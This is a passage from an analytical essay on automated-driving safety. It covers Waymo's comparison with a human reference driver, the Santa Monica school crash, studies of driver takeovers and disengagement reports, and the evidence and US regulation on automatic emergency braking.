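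The comparison with NIEON covers the 16 responder cases that needed urgent action and whose outcome the software could influence. The software avoided 12 of the collisions and NIEON 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% and NIEON by 84%, so less than half as much risk remained with the software.

A lead of two crashes in 16 is very weak evidence by itself. The software's lower injury risk in all six cases that NIEON failed to avoid is stronger evidence. If the two were evenly matched, one of them would come out ahead in all six only about 3% of the time. But all six involved a vehicle turning left across the simulated car's path, and the software did better mainly because it responded earlier. In three of them, NIEON had not begun to act before the impact. The six results are therefore closer to one finding than to six independent ones.

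Scanlon and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo, presented the paper at an SAE congress in April 2026. Its copyright date is 2022, however, so one can learn little from its results about Waymo's current software.

The most important limitation is that NIEON takes over the car at the speed and position Waymo's software has chosen. So the comparison covers only the last-second response, not whether an attentive human would have been in that position. In one of the six cases, NIEON did worse than the human in the original fatal crash. That driver had been travelling just below the speed limit, while NIEON started at exactly the limit, the speed the software had chosen.

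### Santa Monica and the speed before the emergency

This limitation became a matter of public dispute in January 2026. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, at about 8:30 a.m. She had got out of the last car in a queue of five and hurried across the road from behind a large SUV. She had minor injuries.

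Waymo wrote in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, and that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

These figures imply only a small difference in response time. If the car and the human both braked at 8 m/s², slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph would take about 3.2 metres, and slowing to 14 mph would take about 1.2 metres. A car at 17 mph covers the 2-metre difference in roughly a quarter of a second, and software could quite plausibly respond that much faster than a human.

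Critics questioned the speed instead. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Philip Koopman said that a careful, competent driver would have adjusted to the chaos of the school drop-off, or taken another route, and so avoided the panic stop. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026) reported that NHTSA noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The speed limit where the car hit the girl was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier.

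Waymo's figures give Koopman's argument some support. Suppose the attentive human had approached at 12 mph instead of 17 mph and responded just as quickly, and the girl had appeared at the same distance. At 17 mph, the car is 1.2 metres from her when the brakes come on. At 12 mph, it needs 1.8 metres to stop, but it travels 2.2 metres less during each second of response time. If the response takes longer than 0.3 seconds, as a surprised human's surely would, the car has enough room to stop, so a slower reaction from a lower speed would have avoided the collision.

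Both sides may therefore be right, because the software probably responded better than an attentive human would have at 17 mph, but a careful human might well have been driving more slowly. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, asked Waymo to release the video, including the part showing what the girl was doing before she emerged. The NTSB has footage from the car and a school camera but has not yet determined the probable cause.

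Five months after the crash, Waymo (2026) announced a newer reference model, ReD ("Reference Driver"), which it developed with Delft University of Technology. NIEON mainly predicts when a human will react. ReD also models the choice between braking and swerving, and Waymo says ReD can model how a competent driver anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict.

*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes the underlying model. The simulated driver keeps predicting where another vehicle might go, assuming at first that it will follow the rules of the road. When events turn out worse than the driver wants, the model adds to a running total of surprise. Once the total reaches a threshold, the driver drops the current plan and picks the best of a limited number of alternatives, weighing the danger of a collision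 against goals such as keeping up speed and avoiding harsh braking. The model also includes the 0.2 seconds the driver's foot needs to move between the pedals.

Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model by hand until it reproduced human behaviour in two situations, one where the car ahead brakes and one where an oncoming car crosses into the driver's lane. They then tested it with the same settings on a third, where a car pulls out from the right without giving way. They report that the model closely matched human data in all three situations, including response times and the choice of manoeuvre.

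That is a more serious test than most driver models get. But all three situations involve other vehicles and begin with somebody's sudden mistake. They don't show whether the model would slow down beside a queue of parents dropping off their children. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders could try it on the Santa Monica crash if they had the recordings.

### Judging by what the driver could know

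A reconstruction uses everything investigators learn after the crash, which can make a reasonable decision look bad. In the earlier example of a car travelling at 15 m/s, suppose the obstacle is a pedestrian who steps out when the car is 30 metres away but is hidden behind a parked van for the first half second. The driver starts to brake 1.2 seconds after she steps out, and the car hits her at 7.5 m/s. In hindsight, the driver braked about 0.3 seconds too late.

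The driver could see her for only 0.7 of those 1.2 seconds, however. In the invented distribution, two thirds of attentive drivers would have been slower. Stopping in time would have required a response within 0.43 seconds, which only about 2% of them would manage. The response was good, although the outcome was bad. (Whether the driver should have approached a parked van at that speed is another matter, and a court would apply its own standard of care.)

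Hindsight also distorts judgements about which manoeuvre was better. Suppose the driver can either brake and hit the pedestrian at 7.5 m/s or swerve into the next lane, with no time to check it. One time in five, there is a motorcyclist in that lane. An investigator who knows what was in the lane will conclude that the driver should have swerved if it was empty and braked if it wasn't. But the driver couldn't know, so the better choice is the same in both cases. Swerving is better only if hitting the motorcyclist would do less than five times as much harm as hitting the pedestrian.

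An ADS that tracks everything around it can detect whether the lane is empty, so it is fair to judge the system on that fact. The Mountain View driver could see less, but that does not entirely excuse him. He did not need to know what was in the right lane to brake in his own, and at 21 mph a car needs only about 6 metres to stop once it starts to brake. Unless he believed that the other car would hit him before he could slow down, swerving without looking to the right was a mistake even given what he knew.

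Researchers in Graz and at two American universities have proposed a way to put numbers on such judgements. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, start from a model that gives the probability of each possible next event after every action. From it, a computer calculates the highest and the lowest crash probability that any course of action could have produced. The difference is the "scope of agency", which measures how much the decision mattered. A second number places the actual decision within that range:

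quotient = (crash probability of the actual decision − lowest possible) ÷ scope of agency

The method is meant to detect software that steers toward a collision on purpose, which would give a quotient near 1. It could also compare an override with the plan it replaced. Suppose the best course carries a 10% chance of a crash, the worst 90%, the human's override 30% and the system's plan 14%. The scope is 0.8, and the quotients are 0.25 for the human and 0.05 for the system. The system's plan was better, whether or not the override ended in a crash. If the best course carried an 85% chance and the worst 90%, the scope would be only 0.05, and it would hardly matter who had been in control.

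If the result is inconclusive, the method examines similar scenarios, such as ones with a slower car or a pedestrian who is visible earlier, and averages the results. This makes the verdict less dependent on the details of one reconstruction, but the method still requires probabilities that are hard to obtain for a real street.

The analyst must also decide which actions to include in the comparison. Cano Córdoba and colleagues leave out cars that drive unreasonably slowly, because otherwise the best decision might always be to stand still. For the Santa Monica crash, the answer would depend on whether 12 mph past a school at drop-off time counts as unreasonably slow.

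## Do human takeovers prevent more crashes than they cause?

Simulations suggest that Waymo's test drivers prevented some contacts by taking over, and that the takeover in Mountain View caused a crash. Comparing how often conflicts end in a crash with and without a takeover can give a misleading answer about which is more common. Drivers take over mostly when danger is high, so even good takeovers can look harmful in this comparison.

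| Invented numbers | Driver intervenes | Crashes | Crash risk | Driver does not intervene | Crashes | Crash risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy conflicts** | 100 | 1 | 1% | 900 | 18 | 2% |
| **Hard conflicts** | 900 | 180 | 20% | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 181 | 18.1% | 1,000 | 48 | 4.8% |

Intervening halves the crash risk in easy conflicts and cuts it by a third in hard ones. But the overall crash rate is 18.1% with an intervention and 4.8% without, because 90% of the interventions happened in hard conflicts. This is another example of Simpson's paradox, with difficulty as the confounder.

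If the conflicts in which drivers intervened had carried the same risks as those without intervention, about 2% of the 100 easy conflicts and 30% of the 900 hard ones would have ended in a crash, or 272 in all. The actual number was 181, so by this estimate the interventions prevented 91 more crashes than they caused. The table cannot show how many they caused. They might have prevented 91 and caused none, or prevented all 272 and caused 181 new ones.

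The figure of 91 also depends on the assumption that, within each group, the conflicts drivers left alone were as dangerous as those in which they intervened. It is too low if drivers pick out the worst of the hard conflicts, and too high if they overlook the worst ones, perhaps because the hazard is hidden. The benefit would almost disappear if the 900 hard conflicts carried a 20% risk without any intervention.

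### Takeovers that the system requests

At Level 3, the alternative to a requested takeover is usually the automatic stop, and not the system's normal driving.

Much of the research on these takeovers concerns how quickly people respond. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles. They define takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. An earlier analysis of 520 cases, which they cite, found an average of 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 cases from four vehicle manufacturers, the average was only 1.14 seconds. Liang and colleagues see this gap as a reason for caution in applying simulator results to real cars. (The manufacturers' drivers may also have been unusually alert.)

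Takeover time depends on traffic and on how much time drivers have. In one experiment, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. In another, drivers took 2.07 seconds on average when they had 3 seconds before the system reached its limit, and 3.47 seconds when they had 11. Drivers apparently use some of the extra time to look around before they act, so a slow takeover isn't necessarily a bad one.

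The studies in the review recommend giving drivers 5 to 15 seconds of warning. Liang and colleagues calculated that these recommendations exceed the average takeover time by about 6 seconds, since drivers still have to deal with the hazard after they touch the controls. If the request comes too early, though, drivers may take it for a false alarm. Under the UN rule for Level 3 lane keeping, a car normally can't begin its automatic stop until at least ten seconds after the request. Ten seconds is enough for most drivers in these experiments, but not for the slowest.

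Researchers have no agreed measure of a successful takeover. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators, some of which conflict. One study counts a long time to collision (the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing) as good, but another notes that drivers may achieve it by braking abruptly. Neither time to collision nor how abruptly the driver brakes shows whether letting the system stop the car would have been safer.

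### Silent failures

With driver assistance, the driver often has to notice the problem alone. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, put 48 participants in a moving-base simulator and exposed each to six silent failures in a simulated town. Three involved hazards in plain view, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light, and three involved hazards that were hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind a parked car. Half the participants drove by day and half by night.

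Participants took over in 186 of the 218 failures in the reported totals and missed the other 32, or 15%. The odds of a takeover were about 15 times higher by day than at night, and about nine times higher for visible hazards than for hidden ones. Darkness and hidden hazards make a conflict more dangerous and a takeover less likely, which is the opposite of the pattern in the invented table. A comparison of road data that ignores visibility could therefore make takeovers look more beneficial than they are.

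Some of the 186 takeovers probably would not have prevented a crash. Wang and colleagues counted a takeover when the participant turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way. The simulator then paused and skipped the rest of the event as though the participant had avoided the hazard. On average, participants acted only 1.1 seconds before the collision would have happened. At 50 km/h, a car that instantly reaches a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared must start braking at least 0.87 seconds before impact to stop in time, and real brakes take a moment to build up force.

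Three groups of participants also saw displays projected onto the road ahead, which showed the objects the system had detected, its planned path, or both. Marking the detected objects improved participants' awareness of the situation compared with no display. But once the analysis accounted for factors such as awareness and perceived safety, the displays had no clear effect of their own on whether people took over.

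In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when automation steers towards a motorcycle without warning. Their 24 participants, students and researchers at Delft University of Technology, wore virtual reality headsets and held a steering wheel that could push back. The car drove at a constant 50 km/h along a two-lane road with oncoming traffic, and participants had to overtake slower vehicles without any pedals. Once in each of eight automated trials, the system followed a path that would hit a motorcycle unless the participant intervened.

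The participants used two kinds of steering, for four trials each:

- **Shared steering.** The participant and the system both applied force to the wheel all the time, so the participant could correct the system continuously.
- **Traded steering.** The system gave up the wheel when the participant pushed hard enough, and began to take it back after the participant had relaxed for a second.

With shared steering, participants reacted faster and kept a larger margin from the motorcycle. The difference in reaction time was large (1.33 standard deviations), but part of it may be due to measurement, because George and colleagues identified the participant's first response differently for each kind of steering. The difference in margin was smaller, about a third of a standard deviation. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence for a way of evaluating such systems, not as general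 findings about drivers.

George and colleagues expected participants to feel less in control when they reacted late, but slower reactions went with higher ratings of control. They suggest that a late and therefore larger correction may feel more like control than a small, early one. If so, a driver who sincerely reports having saved the situation may have taken over too late.

Neither experiment can show whether takeovers do more good than harm, because the system was wrong in every test event. Both therefore covered only two of the four outcomes of a disagreement, needed overrides and missed overrides. Participants had also practised with the system beforehand, and George and colleagues told theirs to expect dangerous errors. A driver who has commuted for months without a system failure may be much slower to take over.

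People also miss failures when they only have to watch. In *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving*, Xiang, Zhang and Yan (2025) collected 277 clips that drivers had posted online of abnormal events such as swerving within a lane or sudden braking. They asked more than 400 online participants to judge the risk, and about two thirds failed to recognise it before the event. Participants watched a screen and had no car to control, so the figure is weak evidence of how often real drivers would miss the risk. The clips are also a biased sample, since few people post uneventful videos.

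### When the system may be right

A fairer test of human judgement includes cases in which the human should leave the system alone. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, ran such a test with 54 participants. The simulated car gave its accuracy as 60%, 90% or 99%, then made a suggestion, such as avoiding oncoming traffic or carrying on, which participants accepted or rejected by pressing a key. They followed more suggestions as the stated accuracy rose, but the share they followed stayed below that accuracy.

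Following 90% of the suggestions of a system that is 90% accurate may sound sensible, but it wastes some of that accuracy. If the rejected suggestions are no more likely to be wrong than the others, the person makes the right choice this often:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

Accepting every suggestion would give 90%. Rejecting some of them helps only if the person can tell which ones are wrong.

The stakes also matter, because failing to avoid a real hazard is much worse than avoiding an imaginary one. In a separate survey, Zhang and colleagues asked 315 people to rate the possible outcomes from −10 to +10, assuming that the system was always right:

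| Average rating | System suggests avoiding | System suggests carrying on |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver avoids** | 5.57 | 0.25 |
| **Driver carries on** | −3.96 | 2.77 |

Suppose the system suggests carrying on and is right with probability p. On these ratings, the driver should follow the suggestion if:

2.77p − 3.96(1 − p) > 0.25p + 5.57(1 − p)

A suggestion to carry on is worth following when p is above about 79%, and a suggestion to avoid is worth following when p is above about 21%. At a stated accuracy of 60%, the driver should therefore follow only the suggestions to avoid. The experiment had equal numbers of each kind, so a sensible participant in the collision task would have followed half of the suggestions at 60% accuracy and all of them at 90% and 99%. This means a low rate of agreement with the system is reasonable when its accuracy is low but harmful when its accuracy is high.

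Participants in this experiment took 3.5 seconds on average to decide, and the value of their choices, based on the survey ratings, was 15% below the best possible. In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave another 54 people a system that was 90% accurate and set time limits as short as half a second. Under time pressure, people tended to choose the cautious option whatever the system suggested.

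In the experiment, needless caution only wasted time, because participants pressed a key and the car did nothing dangerous. On a real road, "avoid" might mean braking hard in front of a truck, or swerving into a lane without checking it, as the driver in Mountain View did. A preference for avoiding collisions could therefore cause some crashes.

How drivers handle the car just after a takeover can also cause trouble. In *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) modelled three reasons for this: drivers misjudge distances, react strongly to objects that approach quickly, and act with a delay. In tests with 41 people, a version of the model that adjusted to each driver during the takeover predicted hazardous takeovers earlier than versions that did not. The model does not predict whether the automation would have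 done better.

### Takeovers on real roads

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) describes the largest collection of everyday takeovers discussed here, with 16,446 clips from 364 drivers. Each clip covers the ten seconds before and after the driver assistance switched off. The manufacturer's own system was driving in about two thirds of the clips, and openpilot, driver-assistance software that owners can add to their cars, was driving in the rest.

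Most of these takeovers had little to do with a disagreement about safety. In 60% of the clips, the driver was turning, changing lanes, or stopping for something like a red light. Wang and Zhou removed these clips and studied 6,206 takeovers in which the car was keeping its lane or following another vehicle.

In 2,031 of them, the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it. A good takeover can produce the same result, so this does not show that drivers made things worse.

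Suppose a car is 30 metres behind another and gaining on it by 5 metres per second, so the time to collision is 6 seconds. The driver touches the brake, which switches the system off, but takes 0.8 seconds to start slowing the car. By then the gap is 26 metres and the time to collision is 5.2 seconds. If the driver then brakes so that the closing speed falls by 2 metres per second every second, the car stops gaining 2.5 seconds later, when the gap is still almost 20 metres. This takeover would count among the 78.5%, because the time to collision fell from 6 seconds to 5.2.

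Whether it prevented a crash depends on what the system was about to do:

- If the system had failed to detect the vehicle ahead, the car would have hit it after 6 seconds, and the driver prevented a crash.
- If the system was about to brake equally hard at the moment it switched off, the gap would never have fallen below about 24 metres, and the takeover reduced the margin by 4 metres.

The clip would look the same in both cases. Wang and Zhou acknowledge that their observations cannot establish how the conflict would have developed if the assistance had stayed on.

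Wang and Zhou's data do show that drivers choose when to intervene. They fitted a model to the way drivers braked after taking over, then used it to predict how a human would have driven in the seconds before. They compared the car with the model on closing speed divided by the gap, which is 0.10 per second when a collision is 10 seconds away and 0.11 when it is about 9 seconds away. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car's value was higher than the model's, and each extra 0.01 went with about 20% higher odds that they would switch the system off in the next quarter of a second. Real drivers therefore seem to intervene more when the system's driving is riskier, as in the invented table. The effect is modest, though, and adding this difference to the other variables barely improved the prediction of when drivers would take over.

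The best candidates for needed overrides come from a separate review of 749 safety-critical takeovers. In 323 of them, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle in its path. In 97 of those, the video showed a vehicle ahead that was missing from the recorded sensor data, appeared in it late or was described inconsistently. This is consistent with a silent failure, but the recordings don't show whether a sensor, the tracking software or something else was at fault. They also don't show that all 97 would have ended in a crash, since the manufacturer's system may have had information that the recording equipment could not read.

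The 364 drivers are also unusual. Many contributed their own recordings, and people who install recording equipment and experimental driving software probably know more about the software's weaknesses than the average owner does.

### What disengagement reports can measure

A falling rate of disengagements in reports from test cars may mean that the system needs less help, provided that the definition of a disengagement stays the same and the roads and the instructions to safety drivers stay similar. Changing the instructions can change the rate even if the software stays the same.

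Suppose two companies test identical software that makes 10 dangerous errors in 100,000 miles. The first tells its safety drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, and they take over 100 times and catch all 10 errors. The second tells its drivers to wait until a crash seems likely, and they take over 12 times and catch 8. The first company reports one disengagement every 1,000 miles and the second reports about one every 8,300, so the second looks about eight times better even though its drivers missed two dangerous errors.

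These reports omit missed overrides, because nobody switched the system off in those cases. They also cannot show which disengagements were needed. An analyst would have needed the recorded sensor data to find the 29 that led to a contact in Waymo's simulations. A company could lower its total by reducing the other disengagements without making its cars any safer.

### Errors by remote staff

Remote workers can cause harm without steering the car. In one case, a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after a worker gave it incorrect information. To count that as harm caused by human intervention, we would need to know whether the car would have waited if the worker had answered correctly or not at all.

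If a Tesla crashed while one of the company's remote staff was driving it, the crash would be easier to attribute to the human. It would still be unclear whether the human had made matters worse, because the car might already have been stuck somewhere dangerous.

Remote sessions are also a biased sample, because cars request help when their software is uncertain. Errors per mile should therefore be higher in these sessions than in ordinary driving, even if the staff give excellent advice. Waymo's workers mainly respond to requests, and a car whose software misjudges a scene with high confidence may never request help. When a worker holds back a car that could have proceeded safely, there is usually no crash to investigate, though the stationary car can block an ambulance or cause another driver to swerve.

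Companies could resolve this by recording what the car planned before it requested help, what the worker replied and what the car did next. But the companies in Markey's investigation would not disclose how often their staff intervene, so outsiders cannot calculate how often interventions go wrong from the errors that become public.

### What a net count would require

A net count for a particular system and group of drivers would be:

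net crashes prevented = crashes expected if the system had stayed in control − crashes that followed the takeovers

The number of crashes prevented and the number caused must cover the same takeovers. Crash records can supply the number caused, provided that investigators follow each takeover for long enough and include crashes in which another driver swerved and hit someone else. Estimating the number prevented requires simulating every takeover, or at least a random sample, with the same outside checks that Waymo's simulation of the Mountain View crash would need.

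Whether takeovers prevent more crashes than they cause can depend on what share of them were needed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a needed takeover avoids a crash 80% of the time and an unnecessary one causes a crash 1% of the time. Takeovers then prevent more crashes than they cause if at least 1.2% of them are needed. If only 0.1% are needed, which is roughly the share in Waymo's simulations, they prevent more only if fewer than about 1 in 1,250 of the unnecessary ones cause a crash. A rate that low is quite possible, because most disengagements are routine and happen in calm conditions. The silent-failure experiments cannot answer the question because they estimate only how people perform when a takeover is needed.

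A simulator experiment could measure both kinds of error without putting anyone at risk of injury. The system would have to be right in most conflicts and wrong in a few, and the experimenters would disable the driver's controls in a randomly chosen half of them to remove the selection bias. Participants would need many uneventful hours first, because people who expect a failure every few minutes don't behave like ordinary drivers. Disabling the controls on public roads would be indefensible, but a manufacturer could introduce a change that affects how readily drivers take over, such as a better display, in randomly selected cars first. Comparing all crashes per mile between the two groups would show whether the change helped, without having to simulate each takeover.

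None of these studies provides a net count of crashes prevented, and no such count seems to have been published for ordinary drivers. Waymo's simulations for 2019 come closest, but most drivers lack the training of Waymo's operators and use different software.

A convincing count would also require a lot of driving. If takeovers had prevented 30 crashes and caused 20, the difference of 10 would be only 1.4 times its standard error, so chance could easily explain it. With 60 prevented and 40 caused, the difference would be twice its standard error. If crashes prevented or caused by takeovers were about as common as the contacts that Waymo's operators avoided (27 in 6.1 million miles), it would take roughly 23 million miles to observe 100 of them.

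## When should the vehicle overrule the driver?

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) reverses the roles of a takeover. The human drives while the car monitors the road, braking if a crash is imminent and the human has braked too weakly or not at all. Like a safety driver, the system has to intervene early enough to help, but not when nothing is wrong.

### The last moment to brake and the last moment to steer

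The simplest measure of danger is time to collision, but it assumes that neither speed will change. Suppose two cars are travelling 12 metres apart at 50 km/h, and the one in front starts braking at 4.9 m/s². One second later, the calculated time to collision is 1.9 seconds, but if the driver behind does nothing, the cars will crash in 1.2 seconds because the closing speed keeps growing. A good system therefore also estimates how hard the vehicle ahead is braking.

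The system then has to judge whether the driver could still avoid the crash. For a stationary obstacle, the last moment to brake depends on speed:

time needed to brake = speed ÷ (2 × braking)

The driver might also steer around the obstacle. If that means moving 2 metres sideways, and the car can accelerate sideways at 5 m/s², then:

time needed to steer = √(2 × 2 ÷ 5) ≈ 0.9 seconds

This time is the same at any speed. With braking of 8 m/s², and ignoring the moment that brakes and steering take to respond, the last chances come this long before impact:

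| Speed | Last moment to brake | Last moment to steer |
|---|---|---|
| **30 km/h** | 0.5 s | 0.9 s |
| **50 km/h** | 0.9 s | 0.9 s |
| **80 km/h** | 1.4 s | 0.9 s |
| **100 km/h** | 1.7 s | 0.9 s |

At 30 km/h, the system can wait to brake until the driver can no longer steer around an obstacle, and the car will still stop in time. At 80 km/h, it has to brake half a second before that point. If it waits until then, the car will hit the obstacle at about 48 km/h. But braking that early will interrupt some drivers who were about to change lanes.

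### How a driver can cancel the braking

UN Regulation No. 152, which covers emergency braking in cars, allows manufacturers to let the driver interrupt the braking with a deliberate action, such as flooring the accelerator or using the indicator. Some cars also release the brakes if the driver steers sharply. These actions suggest that the driver has seen the danger and has another plan.

Letting the driver cancel the braking also limits the damage when the system is wrong. Suppose a car at 100 km/h brakes at 8 m/s² for no reason, with another car one second behind. The second driver takes 1.5 seconds to respond and then brakes equally hard. If the first car keeps braking, the second will hit it while travelling 43 km/h faster. If the first driver cancels the braking after one second and then holds a steady speed, the gap never falls below about 16 metres.

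Other safety systems give the driver more or less power to win:

| System | What it does | How far the driver can win |
|---|---|---|
| **Intelligent speed assistance** | Warns the driver about speeding or holds the car to the limit | Completely, by pressing the accelerator harder |
| **Emergency braking** | Brakes before a likely collision | Often, by steering or accelerating deliberately |
| **Electronic stability control** | Brakes individual wheels and cuts engine power when the car starts to skid | Not during the skid, though many cars have an off switch |
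| **Pedal-error protection** | Limits acceleration when the driver seems to have pressed the wrong pedal | Not by pressing harder, because a hard press triggers it |

Stability control overrules the driver with little controversy because it helps the car go where the driver is steering. It does this by braking individual wheels, which a driver can't do with the brake pedal.

Pedal-error protection overrides the driver's use of the accelerator. UN Regulation No. 175, which came into force in 2025, requires a test in which the driver of a stationary car fully presses the accelerator with an obstacle 1 or 1.5 metres ahead. The car must either avoid the obstacle or hit it at no more than 8 km/h and at least 30% more slowly than it would without the system. Japan will require such systems in new domestic models with automatic transmission from September 2028.

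Flooring the accelerator can therefore cancel one safety system and activate another. This makes sense because a driver on a motorway may well want to accelerate out of danger, but hardly anyone has a good reason to accelerate hard into a wall a metre away. The test does not cover crashes like the one in Key Largo, Florida, where a driver's foot on the accelerator overrode a Tesla's cruise control at speed.

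### How many crashes does emergency braking prevent?

NHTSA's 2024 final rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, cites IIHS estimates that automatic emergency braking prevents 50% of front-to-rear crashes and 25% to 27% of pedestrian crashes.

A larger 2025 analysis by the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, through which carmakers share data with NHTSA, linked the equipment on individual cars to police crash records. It found that cars with AEB had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes. The reduction was 46% for 2015–2017 models and 52% for 2021–2023 models. For crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles, the reduction was only 9%.

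The benefit also depends on what is in front of the car. The IIHS found that front crash prevention reduced rear-end crashes with other passenger vehicles by 53%, with motorcycles by 41% and with medium or heavy trucks by 38%.

Light and speed matter even more for pedestrians. A 2022 IIHS study found that cars with pedestrian AEB had about a third fewer pedestrian crashes than cars without it, both in daylight and on lit streets after dark, but it found no benefit on unlit roads in the dark. The reduction was also about a third on roads with speed limits of up to 35 mph, but the study found no clear effect at limits of 50 mph or more, or when the car was turning. NHTSA reports that 77% of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, so an average over all crashes probably overstates how many deaths these systems prevented.

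These studies compare real cars on real roads, but many estimate exposure from crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind. If sudden braking causes more of these crashes, it can make the system look better, as with other uses of quasi-induced exposure. For example, if AEB halved the crashes in which a car runs into something but made the car 10% more likely to be hit from behind, the estimated reduction would be 55% (0.5 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 0.45).

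### Braking for no reason

Drivers have complained of unexpected braking in several popular cars. Automotive Fleet lists 2017 to 2019 Honda Accords and CR-Vs, 2019 to 2020 Mazda3s, and some 400,000 Tesla Model 3s and Model Ys covered by an NHTSA investigation. The Tesla complaints concerned Autopilot, whose cruise control can also brake the car, so they may not all be errors by automatic emergency braking.

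In May 2023, NHTSA opened an investigation into false braking by certain Freightliner trucks. It had 18 complaints, and in some incidents the truck stopped completely in its lane. The investigation was still active in November 2026, according to Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking "has not progressed" as expected*. Truckers have also told regulators that overpass shadows and guardrails on bends have triggered braking.

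Complaints show that false activations happen, but not how often. Most drivers who experience one probably never report it, and the complaint lists don't include mileage.

Carmakers used this uncertainty to argue against the American standard, which requires cars to avoid any contact in its braking tests. NHTSA set out their objections and rejected most of them in its second notice under the same title (2024). Toyota argued that braking earlier at high speeds would cause more false activations, because a system cannot predict what the driver ahead intends to do. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, submitted a simulation in which a car had to respond within 0.35 seconds to avoid a pedestrian previously hidden from view. A human driver following the car could not respond that quickly.

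NHTSA replied that the simulation showed how a false activation could cause a rear-end crash, but not that the standard would make false activations more frequent. That is fair, but NHTSA had no data on their frequency either and assumed it would stay the same as in current cars. It also said that the rule's benefits were 17 to 21 times its costs. On those figures, extra false braking would have to wipe out at least 94% of the benefits before the costs exceeded what remained.

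The margin is much smaller for the requirement that the carmakers most wanted to change. They asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h. NHTSA estimated that this would lead to 2,192 more minor injuries to pedestrians each year, 31 more moderate ones, 3 more serious ones and one more death. This loss is only 4.9% of the rule's pedestrian benefits, so a fairly small increase in false braking could cancel out the gain from preventing it. The rule's total benefit therefore does not show whether its strictest part is worthwhile.

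### The American standard and its deadline

The standard is called FMVSS 127 and applies to cars and other light vehicles. Its text, in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, requires the system to work between 10 and 145 km/h for vehicles ahead and between 10 and 73 km/h for pedestrians. The track tests cover a narrower range:

- **A stopped vehicle ahead.** The car must stop without contact from any speed between 10 and 80 km/h if the driver does not brake. From 70 to 100 km/h, the test driver brakes about one second after the warning, and the system has to add enough braking to avoid contact.
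- **A braking vehicle ahead.** Both vehicles start at 50 or 80 km/h, between 12 and 40 metres apart.
- **Pedestrians.** The tests use adult and child mannequins and include near-total darkness, with the headlights on low beam and on high beam.
- **False activation.** In one of two tests, the car approaches a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks. The system may not add 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more to what the driver's own braking would produce.

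Two false-activation tests on a track cannot represent all the shadows and guardrails on real roads. NHTSA relies on recalls and defect investigations to deal with the false activations those tests miss, so some drivers will experience a fault before anyone corrects it.

The standard bars manufacturers from fitting a switch that turns AEB off, with exceptions for police vehicles and for modes such as towing. It covers momentary overrides by the driver in less detail. In the stopped-vehicle test, the driver releases the accelerator within half a second of the warning (unless cruise control is on), so the test does not measure what happens if the driver keeps accelerating.

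NHTSA estimated in May 2024 that the standard would save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries a year. Most manufacturers have until 1 September 2029 to comply. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the deadline to September 2031, and to September 2032 for small manufacturers. The 2029 deadline remains in force until the agency adopts the change, although the title of its announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, suggests a final decision.

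Carmakers have also challenged the standard in a federal appeals court. The court has put the case on hold, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a commentary by the law firm Nelson Mullins.

NHTSA now reports that 2025 models have trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speeds and in low light, and that the technology has progressed less than it expected. The agency was more optimistic in 2024, partly because the share of cars that passed every run of an IIHS test at 70 km/h had risen from 10% to 56% in one model year. It is also asking for data on false braking, which it lacked when it wrote the rule. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous. A delay does harm, but how much depends on how far the systems would have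 improved by 2029.

### Should the machine warn or act?

In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) used probability theory to analyse when a machine should take authority from a driver without the driver's permission. In their first case, the vehicle ahead brakes hard and the driver has not reacted. The computer judges whether the traffic situation is unsafe and whether the driver is already responding, and either judgement can be wrong. It intervenes only if it judges the situation unsafe and detects no response.

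If the situation really is unsafe and the driver really is doing nothing, the chance of avoiding a crash is:

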